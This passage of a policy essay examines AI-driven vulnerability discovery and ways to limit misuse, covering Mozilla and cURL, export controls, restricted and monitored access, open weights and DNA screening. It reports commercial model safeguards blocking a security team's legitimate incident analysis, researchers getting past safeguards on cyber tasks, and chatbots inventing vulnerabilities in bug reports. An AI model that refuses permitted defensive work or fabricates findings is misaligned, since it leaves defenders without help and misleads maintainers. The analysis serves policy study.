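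Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). Mozilla has some advantages over an attacker. It knows its own code, it already had the equipment for large-scale testing, and it plans to have AI check each change before release. If it removes flaws faster than its programmers add them, attackers will eventually have little left to find.

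The number of fixes does not show how close Mozilla is to that point, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers fix 400. If an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random, about six will still work. If the attacker uses a model similar to the developers' that tends to find the same flaws, perhaps none will. The real number is probably in between. Other people had already reported more than a quarter of the website flaws that Thacker and JD submitted, so the overlap was substantial but far from complete.

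### cURL's flood of reports

cURL is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars and games consoles contain it, but the team that maintains it is small. The project used to pay rewards for vulnerability reports. In *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains that people began sending in long, elaborate reports by chatbots, some of which described vulnerabilities that did not exist in functions that did not exist either. The maintainers had to check each one by hand, and in early 2026 they stopped paying rewards.

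By that spring, worthless reports had almost disappeared. The share that described a real vulnerability had recovered to about 15% or 16%, roughly what it was before AI, and many of the other reports pointed to ordinary bugs. But in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg said reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day. At that rate, the team would have to examine about 30 reports a month to confirm about five vulnerabilities. Stenberg called the pressure unprecedented and said his wife had become concerned about his working hours.

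The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. Stenberg (2026) thinks this may have been the project's best decision in a long while, but he does not yet know whether it gave attackers an advantage. In October the project announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities and brought its next release forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious. It had given only two flaws that severity rating since 2021.

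In May, a scan of cURL with Mythos Preview led to only one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. Another 22 vulnerabilities followed, which shows that one reassuring scan, even by a very capable model, is weak evidence that a program is safe.

AI has made flaws easier to find, but people still have to confirm and repair them. Mozilla could put more than 100 people on this work, while a volunteer project may have two or three. An attacker needs only one good flaw. This is one reason Happe and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, even if agents eventually give more people access to good security testing. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, likewise judges that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. The Firefox results do not contradict this, because few organisations have as many staff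 as Mozilla.

### From a fix to a safe computer

A fix protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed flaw reports private for several months to protect users who are slow to update. This precaution is less effective against a system like exploit_agent, which worked out the flaw from the update itself. If AI multiplies the number of fixes, people who install them at once become safer, but those who wait may be in more danger than before, because the fixes reveal flaws that nobody knew about.

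Some owners cannot install the fix themselves. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company that had found an outdated copy of cURL's library on a Windows computer and asked the project to update it. He had to refuse because thousands of Windows programs use the library, many of them install their own copy, and replacing a copy with the wrong version can crash the program that needs it. Only the maker of the program that used this copy could supply a safe replacement, and the company first had to find out which program that was.

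Biological weaknesses take longer to protect against than software flaws. A browser company can fix a flaw and send the new version to every connected computer, but scientists cannot remove a weakness in the human immune system. People can develop a vaccine, but they then have to test it, manufacture it and give it to one person at a time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but no Western regulator authorised a fully tested vaccine until that December, and much of the world waited longer for one.

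Finding weaknesses therefore helps defenders much less in biology than in computing. Defences that work without identifying the disease, such as masks and cleaner indoor air, are the closest equivalent to a limit on login attempts. They work as well against a new airborne disease as an old one, but they have to be in use before people are exposed.

### Disclosing a flaw

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about when to publish what they find. As Happe and colleagues recount, supporters of full disclosure want to publish openly to force software companies to act and to warn other defenders. The companies prefer a private warning, with publication only after a fix is ready. cURL took the private approach with its serious flaw in October. It told some operating system distributors and its paying customers in advance, and withheld the details from everyone else until the release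 date.

Both sides in this debate are thinking of a particular flaw, and publishing it does much less harm once the maintainers have fixed it. Releasing a model that can find flaws in any program never becomes safer in this way. Even if its developer waits until people have fixed everything the model has found so far, the model can still search other programs, including ones not yet written.

### The 2013 export controls

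Governments ran into a similar problem when they tried to restrict attack tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to its list of controlled items. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, they wanted to hinder surveillance software companies such as FinFisher and HackingTeam.

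The definition of intrusion software covered software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data, or makes a program carry out outside instructions. The members controlled the tools for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, apparently so that researchers could still exchange samples.

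Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, supported the aim of protecting dissidents from surveillance but objected that the definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its uses. Antivirus programs and operating systems also change how other programs run, as does Detours, a Microsoft library that engineers use to monitor and repair software. Bratus and colleagues also argued that the exemption for samples helped little, because researchers now share their knowledge through tools that automate the discovery of flaws, and the controls covered those tools.

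One proposal was to control software that sends data out of a computer without informed permission. Surveillance can hardly work without this step, but most security research does not need it.

The controls affected legitimate work. Hewlett-Packard had sponsored a hacking contest in Tokyo that rewarded people for finding flaws so that companies could fix them. It stopped because it feared that Japan's version of the rules could put the company and the researchers at legal risk, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

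When the US government proposed its own version in May 2015, it received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the main objections were that the rule covered far too much, would require licences for a great deal of legitimate work and could cripple research. The government went back to the other members and negotiated narrower wording, which they published in December 2017. The new wording concentrated on tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software and exempted knowledge that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

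The United States published a rule based on this wording in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. It allows exports to most countries without an individual licence, unless the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer without its owner's permission. The rule depends largely on who the user is and what they intend. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) reviewed the debate and found many ambiguities in attempts to define a cyber weapon rigorously.

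A general AI model is even harder to define as a weapon. The 2017 wording could single out programs that control intrusion software because they have a recognisable function. A language model that writes exploits also repairs code and drafts letters, and it has no separate attack component that an official could list. A rule can restrict the whole model, which also takes it away from defenders, or it can restrict certain users and uses, which requires finding out what each user is doing.

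### Four ways to limit misuse

Most proposals for controlling misuse fall under four headings, each with a different cost.

| Control | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Gives selected defenders time to fix flaws | Leaves out other defenders, and lasts only until rival models catch up |
| Monitored access | Lets the company refuse requests and ban users | Blocks some legitimate work and exposes users' data to the company |
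| Open-weight release | Lets anyone defend themselves without permission | Nobody can withdraw the model or enforce its safeguards |
| Controls on physical materials | Apply whichever model the attacker used | Delay legitimate science and do nothing about cyberattacks |

### Restricted release

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. This was an attempt to apply private disclosure to a general tool by giving defenders time to search their software before attackers had anything as good. Mozilla's April fixes are the best evidence that the time was useful. cURL's experience was less encouraging, because Stenberg accepted an offer of access but never received it, and somebody else eventually ran the May scan for the project.

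Defenders with early access to a model keep their advantage until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight ones, have historically been around six months to a year behind the leading American models, though some measurements show the newest as competitive on certain tasks. Defenders may therefore have less than a year to find and fix flaws. In biology, the same delay gives people time to prepare, but they cannot remove the weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

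The US government tried a much broader restriction in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with strict safeguards, and the more restricted Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order. The Commerce Department issued it on 12 June after a company reported that researchers had got past safeguards on cyber tasks. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

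Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not clearly have that power already.

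On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), ending an episode that had lasted 18 days.

Security experts had criticised the order in an open letter. They argued that defenders needed AI to find flaws before their adversaries did, and that Fable's protections were already so strict that people in the field joked about them, as Defense One (2026) reports. They wanted regulators to consult industry and academia, make rules openly and give companies time to correct problems. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they also wrote that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could do what had alarmed the government. But Alex Stamos,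 a security expert who defended Fable, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such results into fully autonomous attacks. If he was right, the government had a much better case for restricting Mythos than Fable.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, interprets the reversal as a sign that a restriction is hard to sustain while similar models remain available. That is plausible, but Anthropic had also agreed to add safeguards, which may be why the government lifted the controls.

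Meanwhile, an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary way for AI companies to cooperate with the government before releasing their most advanced models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners first. Voluntary previews avoid the legal doubts about export controls, but they cover only companies that agree to take part.

### Monitored access and the Hugging Face responders

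A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, refuse dangerous requests and ban accounts, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts it studied. Rescorla considers such safeguards modestly effective but does not think they can stop sophisticated users, who can switch to an open-weight model. He therefore recommends that policymakers focus on limiting the harm from misuse. Safeguards can still be worthwhile if they stop less capable attackers, who may be the people AI helps most.

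Model safeguards can also stop defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help work out from records of more than 17,000 events what the intruders had done. It first tried leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The records contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor any stolen passwords had to leave the company.

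The reactions went further than the evidence. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same abilities. Delangue's business depends on open models, so this conclusion serves his interests. In its own account, his company was more cautious. It explicitly rejected the idea that the incident was an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and recommended that defenders have a model of their own ready before an emergency.

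When Hugging Face wrote that account, it did not know that the intruders were OpenAI's agents in a test. The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender, but it shows little about how well they stop criminals, because no criminal was involved.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement dealt with a similar difficulty in 2017, when they exempted people responding to an attack. An official can ask such people who they are and what they are doing, but a filter may have only the text of the request, which can look the same from an attacker or a victim. A company can reduce the problem by checking defenders' identities in advance and giving them fewer restrictions. This would help a company like Hugging Face more than a small firm that doesn't think about getting verified until it needs help. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly called on AI companies to give access, funding and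 training to defenders, especially those who protect critical infrastructure with few resources.

### Open weights

Hugging Face's responders could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had let anyone download it. A small firm could do the same without proving its identity or sending its secrets to another company. Attackers can too, and nobody can monitor their use of the model or cut them off.

For cyberattacks, these risks and benefits are hard to compare because defenders can remove any flaw they find with the model. The balance also depends on which models people can already download. Releasing a model slightly better than those adds little to attackers' abilities, while releasing the first model that can attack a well-protected network by itself could add a lot.

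The case for open release is weaker for a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. The model would also give defenders some help with vaccines and treatments, but those take months or years to reach people. Many scientists could do this defensive work through monitored access instead, since vaccine research is seldom as urgent as stopping a network intruder.

### Screening DNA orders

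Controls on physical materials apply whichever AI model an attacker used, and even if they used none. Many companies that make DNA to order check the customer's identity and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. If a check stops nine in ten people with no legitimate reason to order, it cuts their chance of success at least tenfold, however much AI has improved the rest of their plan.

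Verifying the customer works the same way whatever the order contains, but comparing sequences depends on recognising dangerous ones, just as signature-based detection in computer security depends on recognising known malware. Screeners therefore have to keep improving the comparison as AI gets better at designing biological molecules. Screening can fail, and it protects best when every supplier takes part.

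Screening DNA orders mostly delays legitimate customers. Suppose suppliers receive 100,000 orders a year, one of which is malicious, and their software flags 1% of all orders. Staff would have to examine about 1,000 orders to find the malicious one. But a two-day delay usually harms a scientist waiting for DNA less than a security team waiting for permission to investigate a break-in.
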